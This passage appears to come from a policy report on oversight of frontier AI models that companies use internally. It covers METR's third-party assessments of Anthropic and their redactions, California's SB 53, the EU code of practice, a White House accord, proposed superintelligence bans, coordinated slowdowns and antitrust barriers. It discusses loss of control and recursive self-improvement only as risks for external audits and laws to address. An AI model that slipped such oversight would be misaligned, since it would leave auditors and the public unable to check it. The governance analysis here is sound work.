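Outside assessors have worked under very different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the agents they use internally. METR reports that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions it lists.

METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it, and could read the model's reasoning. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked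 the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR saw much more information for the November assessment but could publish less of it. Anthropic told METR when unreleased models had become available to most employees, so METR could measure progress that the public had not yet seen. METR did not ask to try those models. It chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, though Anthropic could turn down its requests for information. METR found it hard even to describe some of the material Anthropic redacted without revealing what the company wanted to keep secret.

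Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the race that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which reason applied to which passage.

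Formal reviews of risk reports should give outsiders more freedom. Anthropic's policy lets these reviewers see almost everything, including what the public version leaves out, and publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They must also assess whether the redactions were reasonable. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

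Employees are another check, because they can report violations of the policy anonymously. But since July, Anthropic has had to show the complete risk report to only 200 of them. Before then, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows.

### Laws and commitments in force

Model 2 is a useful test of these rules because Anthropic uses it but does not plan to sell it. Under Anthropic's own policy, if the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The model could still do a lot of research in that time, before outsiders know it exists.

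California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that covers AI models developers use internally. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from that use. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

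SB 53 would therefore cover Model 2 if the model was trained with enough compute. But the public can't read the summaries, and the law focuses on mass casualties or huge financial damage from weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI or loss of control. A company would not have to report that its research had doubled in speed unless the company connected this to one of those dangers. The compute cutoff could also miss dangerous models, because better training methods could produce them with fewer operations.

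The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, and in many cases to use independent evaluators. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and the code also covers the development of those models. But a model that stays inside a company, like Model 2, would probably fall outside the code.

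In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Those standards will probably determine whether the auditors examine models like Model 2. Rules on independence are also important because the companies will hire their own auditors.

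### Disclosure, a ban or a slowdown

One proposal is to make companies disclose how much AI is speeding up their research. After METR's November report, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that lawmakers should see the full evidence. Disclosing the information only to officials would partly address McCandlish's concern about helping competitors, though it could still leak. Officials would also need experts to interpret it, because researchers at METR and Anthropic were themselves unsure what much of it meant.

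OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them (summarized by Kahn). This would stop companies from weakening their promises whenever competition increased. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But enforcing the current frameworks might not slow companies down, because reaching Anthropic's threshold does not require a halt.

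In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. According to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Casar also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Supporters can cite Anthropic's own warning, in its filings, that a company might not recognize a dangerous acceleration until it is too late.

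Reason argues that the broader bill would criminalize AI that already exists. The narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would also need a careful definition. A definition that covers any use of AI to build better AI would apply to what every leading company already does, while one that covers only research without people would let companies continue almost unchanged by keeping one person involved. A limit on the pace of progress would target the danger more directly, but Anthropic has had trouble defining such a limit even for its own use.

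A coordinated slowdown would give researchers more time to improve monitoring and alignment. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's first filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone. In the filing, Anthropic also describes automating the development loop as central to its business and warns that it could lose to its rivals without this automation.

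Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards will set the pace of development. But every company can use this argument, so none would pause first. A slowdown would also need a way to check how companies use their chips, since OpenAI's restrictions in August mostly moved computing to other models.

Antitrust law makes an agreement harder, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

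Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results or information about incidents. An agreement to train fewer models is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent, so companies would probably want Congress to authorize or require it first.
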